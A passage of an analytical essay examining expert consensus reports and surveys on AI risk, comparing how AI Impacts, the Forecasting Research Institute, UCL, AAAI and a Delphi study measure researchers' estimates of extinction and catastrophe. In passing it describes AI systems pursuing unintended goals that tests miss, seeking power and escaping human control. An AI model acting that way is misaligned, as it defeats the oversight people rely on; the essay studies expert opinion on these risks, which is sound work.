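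The essay lists 11 points of agreement. Its authors agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that nobody has solved alignment. They expect AI systems to keep having goals that their makers did not intend and that tests often fail to detect. They therefore think people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical decisions. They also agree that a rapid, secret rise in AI capabilities would be dangerous, whether or not it is likely.

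They still disagree about where the technology leads. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automated AI research, and gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system would need to learn from the real world for a long time, which would limit its pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo and his "AI 2027" co-authors, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, also consider alignment essential, because they expect every other method of control to fail against superhuman systems.

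The project depended on disagreement among its authors, so the group can't be accused of choosing only like-minded people. They also endorsed definite claims, some of which events can contradict, and one already looks wrong. All of them expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Less than a year after they made that prediction, AI systems were producing hundreds of new mathematical proofs. If mathematics counts as science, both camps underestimated the pace of progress.

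The agreement on timing has weakened too. Everyone thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027", forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. This is a less demanding milestone than strong AGI, but the project says progress accelerates once it is reached. Agreement between opponents is good evidence that neither side's bias produced the answer, but it is weaker evidence against a mistake they all share.

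### Who agrees to write such documents

Researchers who think losing control of AI is a fantasy have little reason to spend months writing about it, so the contributors to the larger documents may have been worried already. That would make their agreement weaker evidence of what the field thinks. LeCun, Ng and Jordan are not among the writers or senior advisers of either edition of the safety report, and they are not on the UN panel, though the membership lists don't show whether they were invited.

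Some of the same people also worked on several of these efforts. Bengio has a leading role in the safety report, the Singapore Consensus, the Dialogues and the UN panel. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members, including him, had worked on the first safety report. So had two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Singapore document, and much of the Singapore draft's starting material came from the safety report. Findings repeated across these documents therefore have less support than if four separate groups had reached them.

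There are good reasons to doubt that the safety report drew only on people worried about AI. Governments nominated its advisers, and they had many reasons for their choices besides a nominee's fear of AI. Narayanan, Kapoor and Dietterich all contributed despite their doubts about extinction warnings. The report also gives space to experts who consider a loss of control implausible, which would be odd if only worried people had written it. Its finding that the AI systems of 2025 could not escape human control carries extra weight because alarmed authors would have been tempted to say otherwise.

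Selection bias is a more serious problem for claims about priorities. Researchers who agree on how to study loss of control already think the subject is worth studying, and those who would rather fund work on biased software are mostly outside the group.

### What agreement does to wording

When many people have to accept a text, the easiest way to settle a dispute is to choose a vaguer word. The safety report's statement that some experts find a loss of control implausible and others do not would be true whether the field were evenly split or 95% on one side. The IPCC uses a numerical vocabulary to prevent this kind of ambiguity, but the AI documents mostly lack an equivalent.

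The governments that created the UN panel could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution "out of political expediency", according to Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. The resolution did not set out how the panel should arrive at its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest and approve reports. Such rules matter for the UN panel because four of its members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

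Oweke is not neutral, because he negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more say over its membership. But he also explains why the alternative, a body like the IPCC, is unattractive. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports, and its approval meetings have become harder as climate change has become more political. If a similar body for AI had started work when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, its first report would be due around 2029.

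In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's neutral language hides a political choice. He compares its definition of AI with earlier ones, such as the OECD's from 2019, which described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The UN panel writes of systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio argues that this makes AI seem to have no makers, and that laws based on the definition could overlook the companies responsible. He blames the wording on Bengio's focus on AI that acts in unexpected ways, which he thinks also suits an industry that likes its products to sound powerful.

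He is right about the wording, but his explanation doesn't fit his own chronology. The OECD removed both "human-defined" and "designed" in November 2023, almost two years before the UN panel existed. The rest of the panel's report also says a good deal about developers, including that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and when to release a model, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The definition could mislead a legislator only if they hadn't read the chapter on who builds AI.

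The panel has also been criticised for making no policy recommendations. According to Mila, the co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, left them out deliberately to protect the panel. That is a reasonable defence, since members who disagree about regulation can still agree about evidence, but it doesn't justify imprecise findings. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. By then, the panel could adopt two of the IPCC's practices, tying its words to numbers and publishing its members' dissents, without taking seven years to do so.

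## How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The *International AI Safety Report* says only that expert opinion on losing control of AI "varies greatly". The largest published attempt to measure this variation is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI by Grace and colleagues, run by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts. Its 2023 results led to headlines that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

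### How the survey works

AI Impacts first ran the survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023 with almost identical questions to track changes of opinion. In 2022 it invited a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 people answered. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, raising the number of invitations to about 20,000. About 1,600 emails bounced, and 2,778 people answered, or 15% of those with working addresses.

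The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people who worry about AI or putting off those who don't. As a test, the team offered 5% of the list $50, or a donation of the same amount to charity, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered money responded substantially more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to a random fraction of the participants. This also let the team test wording. Two large random groups should have similar opinions, so if they answer two versions of a question very differently, the difference probably comes from the wording.

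Human extinction came up in two kinds of question. Nearly all participants answered one about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At the end of the survey, each participant also received one of three direct questions. In the most common version, participants had to estimate the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version was about people's inability to control advanced AI causing that outcome, and the third was about the outcome happening within 100 years.

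Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
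| Extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three waves, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. In the same period, ChatGPT came out and respondents' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The mean answer to the direct question without a deadline barely changed, from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023.

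### What a median of 5% hides

On the direct question without a deadline, at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less and 47% answered 10% or more, so very few can have answered in between. The median was 5%, but it would have been 10% if a few more respondents in every hundred had chosen 10%. On the version about people's inability to control AI, 51% answered 10% or more, and the median was 10%. The medians alone make one group look twice as worried as the other, although the shares answering 10% or more differ by only four percentage points.

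The mean is more than three times the median because some respondents gave very high numbers. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 23 percentage points. On the question about long-run outcomes, Grace and colleagues found that one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, while 42% of respondents gave it less than a 5% chance.

Because the answers are so uneven, a writer can make the field look more or less alarmed by choosing which statistic to quote. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, quotes the mean answer to the question with a 100-year deadline, 14.4%, but not the median, 5%. It then lists estimates by well-known individuals, from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

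The survey found no consensus on the size of the risk, though 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Many individuals were also torn, so it would be misleading to sort them into optimists and doomsayers. Of the respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

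Most of those asked also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents had the general public in mind. A researcher can believe without contradiction that most of the public's fears are confused and that a real danger exists.

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade made national news in September 2026, as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). In 2023, between 41% and 51% of the respondents to each direct question had already given 10% or more, but those questions covered severe disempowerment at some point in the future, which is a much weaker claim.

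### How far wording moves the answers

In the 2023 survey, respondents forecast a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but didn't forecast the same chance of machines doing every occupation until 2116. This gap is the clearest evidence that wording matters. It isn't a fluke of one sample, because the two forecasts were also far apart in 2016 (2061 and 2136) and 2022 (2060 and 2164).

Some of the gap may come from how the questions were set up. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated, before they considered all occupations. Thinking about a hard case may have led them to give later dates. They may also have imagined employers actually replacing everyone,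 although the instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption".

A smaller change of format also had a large effect. The team gave half of the participants fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. For machines doing every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. The published dates also depend on the analysis, because analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

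The risk estimates changed less than the predicted dates, but they are not fully consistent either. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the group asked only about loss of control gave higher estimates. Perhaps describing how a disaster would happen makes it easier to imagine.

The question about long-run outcomes has a similar problem. Nearly all its respondents also answered one of the direct questions, where they gave extinction or severe disempowerment an average probability of about 17%. But they gave only 9% to all extremely bad outcomes together, even though that category is at least as broad and they were supposed to assume the machines would exist. The most likely reason is that dividing 100% among five outcomes made them think about the good ones as well.

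Changing the question's format can nearly halve the mean answer, so the difference between 5% and 10% is not reliable enough to base an argument on. The answers still show that many researchers put the probability of a catastrophe well above zero.

Grace and colleagues cite two surveys by other teams that found less concern. In the first, which Zhang and colleagues conducted in 2019 among authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In the second, Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 computational linguistics researchers in 2022. Of these, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. In AI Impacts' survey of the same year, however, a majority gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

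The results differ partly because the teams surveyed different people and asked different questions. Michael and colleagues asked whether people agreed with a statement, and someone who thinks a disaster has a 5% chance might hesitate to call it plausible. Grace and colleagues conclude that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community". That is fair if "widely" can describe a share of researchers between about a third and a little over half.

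### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, objected that respondents had to assume for some questions that high-level machine intelligence would be built. He told Scientific American that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. His criticism applies to the question about long-run outcomes, but the direct questions did not include the assumption and had higher averages, so it cannot explain the survey's headline figure.

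He also doubts that most respondents are "performing a careful risk analysis", and notes that the survey does not ask them to justify their numbers. AI Impacts largely accepts this, but replies that governments have to act on guesses about the future whether they rush a technology or regulate it. That is a good reason to survey researchers, but it does not make their answers more accurate.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. The direct questions are vague about this, but the 2023 survey also included questions about 11 traits that some advanced AI systems might have in 2043, several of which are relevant to arguments about catastrophe. About 82% of respondents thought it likely that such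 systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not. A prominent argument that AI could cause extinction depends on that trait, so some respondents may have had a different kind of disaster in mind.

Some respondents may not have been thinking of extinction, because the direct questions combine it with permanent disempowerment, in which people could survive but lose control of their future. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how the answers divide between the two, and that literal extinction may account for a small part. A headline about AI wiping out humanity therefore overstates the result, even if it quotes the percentage correctly.

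Other critics are suspicious of the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American reports concerns that supporters of effective altruism influenced how the survey framed existential risk. AI Impacts answers that much of the money went to participants, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias while deliberately introducing it. The team registered its analysis in advance and has published the full questions and anonymised answers, so outsiders can check the calculations. Funders' interests could still affect the choice of questions.

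### The people who did not answer

The 2023 survey would exaggerate the field's concern if worried researchers were more likely to respond, since 85% of those invited did not take part. Paul Christiano gave an example in a comment on Grace's summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). If 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but people with that opinion were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, then only about 20% of all those invited would hold it.

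If a share *s* of respondents hold an opinion, and people who hold it are *k* times as likely to respond as others, the true share is *s*/(*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). On the question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad result a probability of at least 5%. The true share would drop below half, and the true median below 5%, if *k* were above about 1.4, which is not an enormous bias.

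AI Impacts has some evidence against this kind of bias. Only about 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering any questions. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to the content.

Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because they fear it. This is the survey's best evidence that its headline figure is not the result of committed safety researchers responding in large numbers.

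This comparison does not settle whether people who dislike the subject skipped the survey, as Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had not taken part. Twelve replied, and two gave reasons related to the effects they expected such research to have. Grace writes that, based on this tiny poll, opinions could account for about 10% of refusals, but she thinks that unlikely. Even if the figure were right and all those people would have answered below 5%, the share answering at least 5% would fall only from 58% to about 53%, provided that the other non-respondents resembled the people who took part. That is reassuring, but 12 replies are very weak evidence.

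The known differences between groups could bias the results in either direction. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often than average, but gave higher estimates of the risk.

Margaret Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the AI Impacts survey had left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. AI Impacts found that authors from the venues it added in 2023 answered much like those from NeurIPS and ICML, but all of those venues are mainly technical. Mitchell was invited to take part but ignored the invitation because she rarely does extra work for strangers. She suspects that this favours junior researchers, who get fewer emails, though Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference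 to estimates of an extremely bad outcome.

The choice of sample can matter far more than any of these biases. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey at Harvard that put nearly the same extinction question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. AI Impacts invited every author it could reach, so its survey is a much better guide to the field than a poll of volunteers like this one.

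### Small probabilities

Many people are unused to thinking about very unlikely events, so "5%" could just mean "probably not". In a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues discuss, Karger and colleagues gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the ordinary way.

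AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%. The theory also doesn't easily explain the many respondents who gave 10% or far more, because they would all have to be confused in the same way. These are good arguments for taking the answers at face value, but they don't show that researchers would give the same numbers after seeing the examples about lightning. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers would test this, since their quantitative training may or may not protect them from the effect.

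### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave of its survey in 2024. In October 2025 it promised the results "soon", but it had not published them by early December 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026, still relied on the 2023 wave for researchers' views on when machines would do every task.

Those views are now badly out of date. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents thought AI would take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, but AI systems were producing such proofs by the autumn of 2026. People who saw AI do this almost two decades sooner than they forecast may also have changed their minds about the risk, but the published survey waves cannot show in which direction.

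More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The panel includes AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

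The panel defined catastrophe much more precisely than AI Impacts had, as AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Participants estimated its probability in each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

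The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before deaths reached the threshold.

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause, including war and natural pandemics. With rapid AI progress, the median was 15% by 2100. When the institute compared each expert's two answers, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Some experts thought AI would be so involved in everything else that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. That makes it harder to judge whether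 AI caused a catastrophe than whether the death toll was high enough to qualify.

The answers were very different for a less deadly event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Experts may therefore be more worried than the public about an event of this size, even if they think AI is unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity. A report that "experts expect an AI catastrophe" could be true or false depending on which event it means.

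Comparing the panel's 2% and 10% with AI Impacts' 5% doesn't show whether researchers have become more worried, because the figures describe different events. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would count for the panel but would fall far short of extinction. If AI permanently took control away from people without killing anyone, that would count as severe disempowerment in AI Impacts' survey but not as a catastrophe for the panel. The panel's figures also cover only the period up to 2100, while the best-known 5% has no time limit.

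The panel's estimates are also conditional, since each assumes a particular speed of progress. Combining them into a single probability requires knowing how likely each scenario is. If progress could only be slow or rapid, a forecaster who accepted both median answers would put the risk by 2100 at 6% when giving the two scenarios equal odds, and at 2.8% when giving rapid progress a 10% chance. Neither number is the panel's own forecast, because progress could also fall between the two scenarios and the median answers may come from different people.

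The institute surveyed a standing panel in 2026, while AI Impacts wrote to thousands of conference authors in 2023. Even if both had asked the same question, their results could differ as easily because they chose different experts as because opinions had changed. To measure a change, AI Impacts would have to publish its 2024 results or ask researchers its old questions again.

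## Which risks researchers put first

In the UCL survey, O’Donovan and colleagues asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Respondents typed their own answers, with no list of risks to choose from.

The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an early summary from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reported that researchers "do not speak with one voice". The full account of their worries followed in March 2026.

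People cite two response rates for this survey, 7.6% and about 4%. The team invited 99,516 researchers, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team then excluded about a fifth of the finished surveys because the respondents had not ticked "yes" on the consent form. That left 4,260, or about 4% of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues report the 7.6% rate, following a polling-industry definition that counts partly completed surveys, but the 4% figure better shows how many of the invited researchers the results describe. Only 3,718 answered the open question.

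The team offered no payment and acknowledges that people interested in the survey's questions were probably more likely to reply. The invitation came from a department that studies science and society, which may have appealed to researchers who already think about AI's social effects. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents came from 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%), but the survey was available only in English.

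### The answers to the open question

The most common worry, malicious use, appeared in only slightly more than one in ten answers, and existential risk ranked sixteenth.

| Worry | Share of answers | What the team counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Criminals or others using AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | AI spreading false or misleading content |
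| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair results from AI systems |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | A few companies or people controlling AI |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |
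| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning to automation |

More researchers named hype than existential risk, and one complained that people treat AI "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Another 1.4% said nothing worried them, and 1.0% feared progress would slow.

Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%). Among respondents who didn't think artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who did. Researchers in companies mentioned jobs and hype more often than those in universities, and almost never mentioned the environment. But the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry and academia, according to Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the answers.

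### How much depends on the sorting

The 3.4% figure depends on how the team defined its categories. They first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it didn't help, so they sorted the answers by hand. One researcher went through a tenth of them and proposed 65 categories. After discussion the team settled on 51, including one for answers that fitted no other category, and assigned up to three categories to each answer. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the result. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how often two people sorting the same answers would have agreed.

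Although the question asked for one thing, the published shares add up to about 137%, so many answers fell into more than one category. The 3.4% (about 126 people) therefore includes everyone who mentioned existential risk, even if they also mentioned something else.

Three related categories, alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), could also include people who fear losing control to AI. Adding them to existential risk gives 10.4%, almost as much as malicious use. Some answers may appear in more than one category, so the actual share could be lower, down to 4.0% if the four overlapped completely.

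The example answers the team published suggest that some of these should count and others should not. One person worried about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. That would have been an existential worry in AI Impacts' survey, whose extinction question included severe disempowerment. Another wrote about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with our interests, which could describe a bank's software today. The example for advanced AI, "I think the most interesting one is AGI", barely expresses a worry. But an answer that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety" went into a separate category for unspecified safety fears, which accounted for a further 1.6%.

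Anyone who merges these categories should also merge the ones about how people use AI. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, after allowing for overlap. Even on the most generous count of worries about advanced AI escaping human control, worries about how people use AI were about twice as common. The 3% figure depends heavily on how the answers are sorted, but this comparison holds for most ways of sorting them.

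It is less clear what respondents who worried about misuse feared. The published example of "misuse" describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malicious use. Karanam found that few respondents described a particular kind of misuse. Someone who wrote "bad actors" might have been thinking of a phone scam or an engineered pandemic. The survey shows that few researchers put rogue AI first, but not how many put catastrophe first, because people can also cause a catastrophe with an AI that does exactly what they ask.

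### How 3% and 5% fit together

Suppose that 100 researchers each put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%. They also all think that AI will almost certainly spread false information and will quite likely put many people out of work. When asked what worries them most, 97 name misinformation, job losses or fraud, and three name extinction. A survey of their estimates would find a median of 5%, and a survey of their main worries would find that 3% put extinction first, without any of the researchers contradicting themselves.

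The two findings therefore do not conflict, but the example relies on an assumption about what "most worries you" means. A researcher who ranked dangers by expected deaths would put extinction first even at a 5% probability, since 5% of eight billion people is 400 million. Most of the 100 imaginary researchers must be using some other standard. They might reasonably put first what is already happening, what they understand best, or what they could do something about.

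Some people who write "5%" may also mean little more than "probably not", in which case their worries are a better guide to their beliefs than their numbers. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same respondents how likely extinction is and which risk worries them most, then ask those who gave extinction 5% or more but named another risk why they did so.

The 3% figure can't be turned into a probability either. It would be the same whether the other 97% of researchers thought extinction impossible or all gave it a 20% chance but worried more about a nearer-term risk. O'Donovan and colleagues object that surveys asking for probabilities hide the diversity of researchers' opinions. That criticism is fair, but a question that lets researchers choose only one worry doesn't measure how seriously they take the others.

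Only 1.1% of answers to the open question in the UCL survey mentioned the data that companies use to train AI. Yet more than 65% of respondents thought companies should have to either get permission before training on publicly available text and images or let creators opt out. Extinction could likewise concern many researchers who did not name it as their greatest worry, so Karanam's conclusion that AI researchers do not seem to be concerned about it goes further than her evidence. Her survey shows only that it is rarely their chief concern.

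### The same researchers with a list

O'Donovan and colleagues also gave respondents a list of possible harms and let them tick several. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, 59% an increase in cybercrime, and 47% a decline in social interaction.

Misinformation ranks near the top in both the open question and the list, but the share of respondents who mention it rises from about 9% in the first to 77% in the second. Privacy's rank changes much more. It was ninth in the open question, with 4.0%, while the use of data without consent came second on the list. Fraud and security together accounted for at most 2.1% of the open answers, but well over half of respondents ticked cybercrime on the list. A list reminds people of harms they accept as real but would not have thought of first, and makes them less likely to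 name harms it omits.

The list came from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, so the team could compare researchers' answers with the public's. The three most common choices were the same in both groups. Researchers' fourth most common choice was reduced social interaction, while the public's was worse customer service. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world, although the team found no major differences between those in Britain and the rest.

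Researchers and the public disagree more about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public. Among researchers, 54% saw more benefits than risks and 33% saw a rough balance, according to Tech Brew.

A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2025, helps to explain how people can tick many harms and still favour the technology. They contacted the corresponding authors of published articles, and about 8% responded. Instead of ranking risks, they sorted people into groups with similar patterns of opinion about risks and benefits. O’Donovan and colleagues summarise the results:

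| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, so a journalist could accurately quote them as either enthusiasts or worriers. The sceptical group was about the same size as the 9% in the UCL survey who thought the risks outweighed the benefits. This is some evidence that neither result was due to chance, though the two teams asked different questions.

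### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its own community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, two thirds worked mainly in academia and just over half were in North America. Asked about the most pressing ethical challenges, 75% chose misinformation, 58.75% privacy and 49.38% responsibility, meaning who should answer for what AI systems do.

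These figures come from only some of the respondents, because people chose which topics to answer questions about. Just under a third answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, for example. The report does not give the number for ethics and safety, but nearly all the percentages in that part are exact multiples of 1/160, so probably about 160 people answered, or a third of the total. Because they chose the topic, they may care about it more than other respondents do.

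Their order, with misinformation first and privacy second, matches the order in the UCL survey, where respondents ticked risks from a list. This is good evidence that researchers put familiar harms in this order when they can choose several, but little evidence of how they would rank extinction against those harms.

In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly. 76% thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. Those who doubted that scaling would be enough had less reason to put the dangers of superintelligence first. The survey predates the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so those doubts may have weakened since.

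About 56% of those who answered the ethics questions thought that people working on present harms should coordinate better with those working on long-term ones. Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who led the chapter on those questions, say it is misleading to label today's harms "ethics" and future ones "safety", because AI can be unsafe today and building AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong.

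### Asking how bad it could get

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study, asked 272 experts how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over the next five years. The risks came from a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had condensed 1,725 entries from 74 earlier lists. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026.

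For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and then assuming that those institutions would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

If nothing changed, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The five risks with the highest expected severity were these:

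| Risk | Experts in the area | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
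| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons, hacking computers or self-copying. The harm could come from people misusing these abilities, from accidents or from the AI pursuing its own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems as a result.

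The order of the top five risks means very little. Three tie on severity, and only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate the first from the fifth. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimated chance of catastrophe, but its interval overlaps those of the other four. The categories overlap too. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, as the study acknowledges. The study lists AI pursuing its own goals as a separate risk, with about a 17% chance of catastrophe. As in the UCL survey, a danger can look larger or smaller depending on how many categories it is split across.

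The order also changed when the experts assumed there would be efforts to reduce the risks. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but competitive dynamics dropped out of the leading group, and environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) joined it. One expert wrote that inequality is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems", which would explain why modest measures might do less about it than about a race between companies. But the experts had to imagine the measures for themselves, so some may have pictured a strict law and others a voluntary code.

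### What counted as a catastrophe

"Catastrophe" has a much broader meaning here than in the surveys about extinction. It could be more than a million deaths, financial losses of over $100 billion, "authoritarian lock-in", a collapse of infrastructure across several countries, or a global loss of privacy. The scale covered ten kinds of harm in all.

The financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach. If $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths, each death is equivalent to only $100,000. The team first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some existing harms cost more than that each year. A 21.5% chance of catastrophe is therefore not the same as a 21.5% chance of a million deaths, because an expert might have been thinking of a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody.

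This also helps explain why the figures look so high next to the Forecasting Research Institute's. Its median expert gave 1% for 2030 with rapid progress, but the panel's threshold for deaths was about 800 times as high.

### Who was on the panel

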